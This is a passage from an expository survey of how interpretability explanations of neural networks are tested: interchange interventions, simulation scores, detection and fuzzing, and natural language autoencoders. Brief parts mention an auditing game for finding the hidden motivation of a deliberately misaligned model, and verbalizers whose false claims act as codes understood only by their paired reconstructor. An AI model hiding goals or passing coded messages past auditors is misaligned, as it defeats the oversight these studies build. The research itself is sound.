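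However, restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store variables nonlinearly, including recurrent networks that store sequences. A linear test could miss a real variable in such a network.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) showed that a linear swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose neuron u is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Neuron v can change the verb, but it is 0 on every normal input. A researcher takes a plural sentence, at (1, 0), and copies its component along the diagonal between u and v into a singular sentence, at (0, 0), which moves the singular sentence to (0.5, 0.5). The verb changes because v is now 0.5, so the swap counts as a success, although neither neuron normally carries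 the subject's number to the verb. Defenders of these methods replied that such illusions may depend on how researchers evaluate the swap and what they mean by a cause.

In this example, the swap gives v a value it never normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this as a general risk of causal interventions and proposes a training penalty that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. The penalty should help with dormant neurons like v, but it might not stop an unrestricted map, because a researcher who needs the answer 32 could pick an activation almost identical to the one for 15 + 17.

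Random controls are more direct. A researcher can repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network of the same design and count only the difference. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps scored 100% on the two-name task with both the trained and untrained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, so the difference would be zero. A related control swaps a random subspace of the trained network. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) combines this control with a linear map and a baseline for what a swap achieves without capturing any mechanism, and counts only the learned subspace's margin above that baseline.

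Another check is to test the map on new inputs. In the main two-name experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names not used in training, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. This result is the best response to the problem of the 100% scores, because it separates a trained network from an untrained one without assuming that the variable is linear. It also suggests that a lenient test accounted for much of those scores.

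Neither control can determine which algorithm a trained network uses. In the "P, Q, R" task, both candidate algorithms fit a network that has learned the task, so a worse result on an untrained network would not distinguish between them. Researchers could also penalize the complexity of the map, measured in bits for example, so that a simple map to one algorithm would score better than a complicated map to another.

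### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

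They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Of all the possible circuits, 85 reproduced XOR perfectly when run alone. For each of these, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several labels. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has the value 0 if neither is on, 1 if one is, and 2 if both are. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts any value above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if she counts only 2 as "true". Either label may fit the rest of the circuit if other neurons supply what is missing. The best label is probably "how many inputs are on", which the search excluded because it allowed only logic gates.

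Méloux and colleagues then started instead with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tested two of the 56 XOR formulas they had identified. Both had perfect interchange accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements, not counting those that were only less complete versions of others.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

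These are toy networks, and the totals overstate the problem because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Méloux and colleagues also question whether uniqueness matters. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but the tests can't show whether a neuron means AND or OR, because they accept both.

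### When different circuits do the same thing

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer some reassurance about circuits in larger models. They studied how models copy from earlier in a sequence, such as by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the words were, and used an automatic method to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. A researcher who compared only the circuit diagrams might have concluded that the models use a different mechanism to copy rare words.

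Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other kinds of words. The connections specific to one kind generally helped with all of them. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare-word and common-word inputs also worked. Even repeated searches with the same kind of word found different connections. The circuits thus seem to be samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

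A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to find a difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the same pipeline detected the difference. The pipeline can still miss very small effects, as well as differences between word positions or between features within one component.

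This makes the 85 XOR circuits less worrying, since many of them may also be variants of one mechanism. It helps less with the 536 labellings per circuit, because Makou and colleagues show that the circuits are interchangeable by comparing what they do, without having to say what any component represents.

### A subspace for "arithmetic truth"

A causal match can be real even when the matched variable is mislabeled. The 2026 workshop study *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applied distributed alignment search, the standard method for training a linear map, to three language models verifying arithmetic. It found a subspace that looked like a variable for whether the arithmetic was true. Intervening on this subspace could change the models' wrong answers to right ones.

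The study then trained *probes*, small models that predict a property from activations. On held-out samples, a probe for the true answer did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's prediction was perfectly accurate. The subspace therefore held the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was correct.

The swaps missed this because the truth variable in the proposed algorithm always has the same value as the output. Suppose a model has to classify "23 + 45 = 68" as true or false, and the proposed algorithm works out the truth and reports it. Swapping "the truth" should then have exactly the same effect as swapping "the answer the model is about to give". A swap that corrects a mistake is not special evidence for truth either, because there are only two possible answers, so anything that flips a wrong one makes it right.

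The probes could distinguish the labels "prediction" and "truth" only on samples where the model was often wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a probe that reads its prediction perfectly also matches the truth 90% of the time, so "truth" looks like a good label for what the probe reads. Since one probe was perfect and the other was at chance, the held-out samples presumably contained about as many wrong answers as right ones.

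The problem here seems to be a wrong label, not missing meaning. "The model's prediction" is easy to understand, and it passed the test that "truth" failed. The nonlinear maps on untrained networks are a different kind of failure, because those networks had not learned the variable and a better name would not have helped.

The correct label is less informative than the wrong one, though. A variable for truth would have helped explain how the models check arithmetic, but a variable for the prediction leaves open where the prediction comes from. The mistake also matters in practice, because someone who trusted the label "truth" would have expected the subspace to carry the improvement in the models' answers when they wrote out their reasoning first. The improvement bypassed the subspace.

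### Finding inputs that separate two labels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general account of this kind of mistake. If steering along a direction reliably changes the output, researchers have found a way to control the network. To claim that the network represents a concept along that direction, they also need evidence that steering works on other kinds of input and that its effects are specific to the concept. Ideally, interventions on the direction should also combine with other interventions as an algorithm predicts. The paper exambines 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and finds that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. It attributes this to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

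Evidence can't show which of two labels is right if they always go together in the data, as "French" and "recipe" do in the causal scrubbing example. To tell them apart, researchers need a *contrast set*, a set of inputs on which the labels lead to different predictions. In the arithmetic study, the models' wrong answers served as the contrast set.

A contrast set is harder to build when nobody has thought of the rival label. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a rival label in the pattern of failed swaps. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(X and Y) or Z", where X, Y and Z are each true half the time. At an early point in the network, they found a subspace that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%.

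They swapped this subspace between many pairs of inputs and searched for a large group of inputs in which nearly all swaps worked. For most inputs in that group, "X and Y" was false, so the final answer was the same as Z. The subspace tracked Z, and the label "final answer" had done well because Z and the final answer often agree. A subspace that held only Z would pass about 81% of random swaps. It would pass whenever the swapped-in Z is true, which is half the time, and in 62.5% of the remaining cases, where "X and Y" has the same value for both inputs.

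Li and colleagues repeated the procedure and found a variable for "X and Y", then one for X, until they had recovered the whole formula. They could describe each group of inputs in words because they already knew the values of X, Y and Z. They could also use the features of a sparse autoencoder to predict which group an input belonged to, but those features need labels of their own.

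## Predicting a component's activations from its description

A label lets a reader predict when a component will be active. A neuron that represents color words, for example, should respond to "green" but not to "bought". Researchers can test the label by using it to predict how active the neuron will be on new text, then comparing the predictions with the real activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this test in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using language models both to write the labels and to make the predictions.

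### The simulation score

Bills and colleagues studied the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and used the much larger GPT-4 to explain them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

1. *Explain.* Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, find the 20 that activate the neuron most, and show them to GPT-4 along with the activations. GPT-4 writes a short label.
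2. *Simulate.* Give GPT-4 the label and some other texts, without the activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be on each *token*, which is a word or part of a word.
3. *Score.* Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The result is the *simulation score*. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

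r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Here is a made-up example with five tokens and two candidate labels:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "color words" | Predicted from "people's names" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr | 0 | 0 | 5 |
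| Brown | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| bought | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| paint | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and each set of predictions averages 3. For "color words", the numerator is 55 and the denominator is √(46 × 80) ≈ 60.7, so the score is 0.91. Predicting too much activity on the surname lowers the score slightly. For "people's names", the numerator is −20 and the score is −0.33.

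The relabelling argument doesn't apply to this test, because the score depends on the label. In the three-part adder, the label "carry" gives B a score of 1. If the researcher swaps the labels of A and B, the predictor will forecast the last digit of the answer instead, and B's score will fall to about −0.58.

Labels written by GPT-4 could score well by helping another copy of GPT-4 predict activations, even if they mean little to people. Bills and colleagues checked for this by asking people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

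### Scores in 2023 and since

According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (roughly 1 in 300) had labels that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also worked worse on larger models.

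A low score can mean that the label is bad or that no short label would fit, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues therefore also looked for directions in activation space that are easier to explain, alternating between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for these directions.

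Recent scores are higher, but they come from different procedures. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several labels, one for each kind of text that activates it, and repeatedly revises them to raise their scores. Average scores in three open language models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the layer. These figures cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, with an average of two to six labels each, so they don't show how much better a single label has become. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports average simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705 for sparse autoencoder features in a small Pythia model, depending on the text collection.

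### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute at that scale. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. They point out that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all.

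In *detection*, a language model receives the label and five texts, and must pick the ones that activate the feature. If the label is about American football positions, specifically the tight end, the model should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In *fuzzing*, each text has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. For the same label, it should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject a mark on "about".

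A label that identifies the right kind of text can do well in detection even if it is wrong about which word matters, while a label that identifies the right word can do well in fuzzing even if it omits the context that word needs. EleutherAI, the research group that developed both tests, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would probably do well in fuzzing, because a mark on "stop" is usually right in texts that activate the feature. Detection could show that the label lacks context, but only if some of the texts that don't activate the feature contain phrases such as "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest using both tests to check that a label succeeds for the right reason.

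### Labels damaged on purpose

"The word stop" is too broad a label for that feature, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 ways of scoring labels can detect these faults. It treats a label as a list of the inputs the label covers. The *missing labels test* deletes a random half of the list, which is like describing a "cat" neuron as "black cat". The *extra labels test* adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which is like describing the same neuron as "animal". Either change makes a good label worse, so the label's score should fall.

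They ran both tests on real neurons in image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The results for real neurons include:

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
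| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

*Recall* is the share of activating inputs that the label covers, and *precision* is the share of covered inputs that activate the neuron. *F1* combines the two. *AUC* measures how reliably the label ranks activating inputs above the rest. The only other metrics that passed were cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap between the two lists), and the area under the precision-recall curve.

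The last row of the table is the most troubling, because researchers usually calculate the simulation score from a top-and-random sample, which combines the texts that activate the neuron most with random ones. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and its label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label is wrong about half the texts it covers, and its correlation with the neuron over all 10,000 texts is 0.71. But if a researcher scores it on the 10 activating texts and 10 random ones, there is only about a 1% chance that the sample includes any of the label's mistakes, so the correlation will almost always be 1. Accuracy also hides these mistakes, because the label is 99.9% accurate even over the full 10,000 texts. Detection probably has the same weakness as simulation when its non-activating texts are random.

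Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and checked whether correct labels scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, correlation averaged 0.88 when computed over a uniform sample and 0.66 over a top-and-random sample.

Uniform samples have to be large, since few texts activate any given neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses *importance sampling* to make smaller samples sufficient. Human raters see the most informative inputs more often, and those inputs then get less weight in the calculation to remove the bias. For neurons in image models, this took about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

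Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how active a component is. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct label and a wrong one that swapped the inputs causing high and medium activity. Yes-or-no tests, including one like fuzzing, scored the correct label higher for at most 22 of the features. A test based on predicting which band the activation falls in did so for 67. Zhang and Wang's own test, in which a language model ranks three inputs with low, medium and high activation, did so for all 80.

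### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, assuming that a higher average score means the features are easier to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the scores are stable enough for this. They kept the features the same and varied the text dataset, the random draw of activating examples, the labeling model, and the wording of the labels. They also compared three autoencoder designs.

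Together, these choices accounted for more of the variance than the design did, for every metric and both language models in the study. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on the larger model, Apertus-8B, where the collection of text accounted for 50%.

Scores for individual features were especially unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. When they redrew the examples for Pythia-160M, the correlation was −0.02 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. A feature's simulation score on one draw gave almost no information about its score on the next. The ten highest-scoring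 features overlapped between draws about as much as they would by chance. New examples can lead to a new label, but the labels remained similar in meaning even when the scores changed a lot.

Some variation between collections of text may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But this doesn't explain the differences between two general collections of web pages, whose top-ten lists for simulation overlapped less than chance would predict.

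The results were much better when only the wording of the labels changed. On Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation was 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, so these scores seem to depend on what a label means, as they should in a test of understanding. The correlation for fuzzing was only 0.24, so its scores may depend partly on word choice.

The study used one scoring model, one layer of each network and at most 267 features per condition, so the percentages are approximate. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before concluding anything from a difference in scores.

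### Labels that fit by coincidence

Averaging over many draws would not expose a label that names something merely correlated with what the component represents. One example is the label "truth" for the subspace that looked like a variable for truth but held a model's prediction about arithmetic. If half of the statements are true and half are false, and the model is right about 90% of each kind, this label would have a simulation score of 0.8, high enough to count among the best labels of 2023. OpenAI acknowledges that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they "are simply describing a correlation".

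In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues looked for counterexamples to OpenAI's best labels. They took 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether these activated the neuron. They also collected text that did activate the neuron and checked whether the label covered it.

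Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. More than a third of the examples that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and the labels missed half of the examples that activated their neurons. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The labels were still far better than random ones, with an average F1 of 0.56 compared with 0.

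Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten texts per neuron, five of them random, and a random text is unlikely to contain "2001". So the label will probably get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng later ran tests showing that this is a general problem with top-and-random samples, and they cite it as the reason for Huang and colleagues' low F1 scores.

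Some labels were too vague to test reliably. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include all Italian food. Two predictors could interpret such a label differently and get different scores. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their test and suggested that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

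### What a component's activity causes

A label can correctly describe when a component is active without describing what its activity does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "periods" would get the same simulation score in either case, and even if the neuron had no effect on the rest of the network.

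Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on OpenAI's labels, using interchange interventions. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) and simple tasks that depend on them and that GPT-2 XL gets right, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". If certain neurons represent locations, then replacing their activations with those from a sentence about France should change the answer from Ottawa to Paris. Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how confidently OpenAI's method gave them a label for the concept, then swapped the activations of larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking.

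On most tasks, the neurons with the best labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those with number labels had more effect than random neurons, but much less than neurons selected by a simpler method. Huang and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's activity tracked the relevant words in the test sentences, and in the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

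The simpler method also relies only on when neurons are active. Activity on the right words can evidently help locate the neurons that matter, so part of the problem was that the labels described that activity poorly. The comparison slightly favors the simpler method, because it used the test sentences themselves. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. A correct label can therefore fail this kind of test if the network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons.

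Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal score of their own, the *ablation score*. It replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation).

The ablation score is 1 if the predictions are as good as the real activations for producing the output, and 0 if they are no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues found that correlation, which takes less compute, was a reasonable substitute, and used it for most of their results. The ablation score shows whether errors in the predicted activations matter to the network, but a label can score well without describing the neuron's effect on the output. Someone who knows that a neuron is active on periods can predict its activations well and get a high score without knowing whether it affects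 capital letters.

Later work on sparse autoencoders has started to label features by their effects on a model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. To score a label for such a feature, they intervene on the feature while the model generates text, then measure how much the intervention raises the probability that another language model assigns to the label after reading that text.

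Two features can also have different triggers and nearly the same effect. Zhang and Wang describe a pair in Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the activations in a set of prompts, both raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects on the output pointed in almost the same direction. The labels "the" and "possessives" would accurately describe when the features are active, but someone using them to choose a feature for steering would expect two different results.

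## Rebuilding activations from text descriptions

A simulation score tests the label of one component at a time. A language model's activation vector contains thousands of numbers, and researchers often want to know what they represent together at one point in a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a method for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

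A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation vector into a short English description, then turns the description back into a vector. If the second vector is close to the first, the description must contain much of the information in the original. Nobody can look up what an activation means, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, counts an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026).

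### From activation to text and back

The method starts with three copies of a language model. The first is the *target*, the model researchers want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. Training turns the second copy into a *verbalizer*, which writes the descriptions, and the third into a *reconstructor*, which reads them.

1. Run the target on a text and record the activation vector h at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Rescale h to length 1.
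2. Insert the vector into the verbalizer's prompt, where a word would normally go. The verbalizer doesn't receive the text, only the vector and a request to describe it. It writes a description z of a few short paragraphs.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which outputs a vector ĥ.
4. Calculate the squared distance between h and ĥ.

Training minimizes the average of this distance over many activations, which is the loss:

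L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with small corrections that move ĥ towards h. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it outputs words, which can't be adjusted in small steps, so it learns by trial and error. For open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

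Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Suppose the activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared distance of 0.24 from the originals. FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the mean would score 0.

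Fraction of variance explained (FVE) weights information by how much it changes the activation vector, which may have little to do with how much a reader cares about it. If only 0.1% of the variance reflects whether the model is about to lie, descriptions that never mention lying could still score 0.999.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early experiments they turned into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The first of two additions that prevent this is a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

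The second addition is a penalty during the main training. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next word with those it had after the warm start. Leaving out some details, the verbalizer tries to maximize

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL(verbalizer now, verbalizer after warm start),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The verbalizer can therefore change its style only if the change improves the reconstruction enough.

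### What readers could learn from the descriptions

The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict some of what an activation encodes, such as a user's occupation when the conversation gives it away. Performance improved during training in all five settings for all three models, but some gains were small. Accuracy for Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%, so after the warm start the descriptions already contained most of what readers could use to answer them.

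Anthropic also ran an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model that simply read the original text would probably do well in all of the first five settings. A good score there shows that the description recovers information about the text, but not how the target uses that information. Chalnev found that descriptions from his version were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

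In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and made a harder test by pairing similar texts that have different answers. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but differ on who lent the book. A language model answered each question twice, once with the description from the right text and once with the description from its partner. After the warm start, the right description typically made the correct answer 2 to 3 times as probable as the partner's description did. Within a few hundred steps of training on reconstruction, this rose to between 3 and 11 times. The training therefore added specific information as well as a better sense of the topic.

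### How often the claims are false

Descriptions that help a reader answer questions can still contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check them against the text. Claims about themes, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person or other entity and 24% for specific details, such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, if a passage mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king of that dynasty whom the passage does not mention.

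This rate stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models, but Lek and colleagues found that it got worse in their open models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. These percentages include claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out, as well as false ones.

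In one example, the text identifies Jonn Hart as a stage name and gives the real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but it gives three different names, all wrong.

### An autoencoder that starts from false descriptions

The warm start relies on Claude's guesses about what a model might be "thinking". In the summer of 2026, two researchers tested how much these guesses matter by changing them. They used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and changed only Claude's instructions. The control, with ordinary instructions, reached an FVE of 0.70.

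First they added the same sentence, that Carthage must be destroyed, to the end of every summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. The sentence had disappeared from every description within the first 100 of about 780 steps of the main training. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never varies uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

Next they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into each summary, to make it harder to remove. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end of training, 2 descriptions in 1,000 still mentioned it, without praise. Training on reconstruction can therefore remove irrelevant material.

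The third experiment replaced Claude's guesses with falsehoods. Claude had to identify the important features of each text, then write something related but untrue. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then trained the autoencoder as usual. To measure the results, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim for *plausibility*, meaning whether it is true of the text.

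| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Starting from false descriptions made reconstruction much worse at first, but training almost closed the gap with the control, even though about 99% of the claims in the final descriptions were implausible. Training made these descriptions slightly more truthful, while it cut the share of plausible claims in the control's descriptions by almost two-thirds.

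These results come from one small, fairly old model, with a fifth of the usual number of documents and a language model as the judge. The control's low rating is probably not a quirk of that judge, since Lek and colleagues used a different judge on Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model and found support for only about 7% of its claims. Larger models may do better, judging by the figures for Opus 4.6. But the Opus autoencoder had an FVE of only 0.61, so ranking the two autoencoders by FVE would have favored the one whose descriptions were much less truthful.

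### Why false descriptions can score well

One of the researchers' two hypotheses is that a few true statements are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the trained verbalizer learned to do the same. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026) had already found that the last word matters a great deal for Gemma 3 12B. That model's descriptions usually have three parts, on the kind of document, the nearby text and the final token, and removing the third hurt reconstruction much more than removing the other two together. The researchers also trained a Qwen autoencoder on only the final paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached 0.67.

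In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims more directly by replacing 1,517 of them, one at a time, with false alternatives in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the replacements. The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general subject seems to account for most of the score. Simple probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details may not be in the activation, in which case the verbalizer can only make them up.

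The other hypothesis is that the false claims are a kind of code. If they vary regularly with the text, the reconstructor can learn what each one stands for, because the two models train together. Any reversible rewording of the descriptions leaves the score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes it, just as reversing the code for the carry leaves interchange accuracy unchanged if the next step of the algorithm changes to match.

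For the three-part adder on 27 + 58, one verbalizer might write "last digit 5, carry 1". Another, trained on swapped labels, would write "last digit 1, carry 5". A reconstructor trained alongside the second verbalizer would put both numbers back in the right places, so both verbalizer-reconstructor pairs would get the same score. The relabelling argument therefore still applies, in a modified form. The score does depend on the words, but only through a reconstructor that has learned to use them the same way as the verbalizer.

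The penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start whether or not the warm start was truthful. It may even have helped preserve the falsehoods in the third experiment.

Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew every fact. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never been trained with that verbalizer, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

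Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is not hidden in the exact wording. It doesn't rule out codes made of false statements, because all three changes preserve what the statements claim.

The two hypotheses are compatible. The first has more direct support for Qwen, since researchers have so far found codes of the second kind mainly in artificial settings. A quick follow-up experiment suggests that activations can be reconstructed from quite different kinds of text. This autoencoder's outputs began as attempted quotations of the last 64 tokens of the text and ended as loose imitations of the text instead of descriptions, with an FVE of 0.67. When the reconstructor received the real last 64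 tokens, FVE was 0.81, higher than with any of the Qwen descriptions.

### True information that earns nothing

A description can also be true and informative without improving the reconstruction. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The reconstructor must pick one direction. Its squared error is 0 if it picks correctly, 4 if the activation points the opposite way, and 2 if the activation is perpendicular to its guess, for an average of 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but if the reconstructor then picks left or right, its error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, which still averages 2.

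In general, if μ(z) is the average of all the length-1 activations that fit a description z, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

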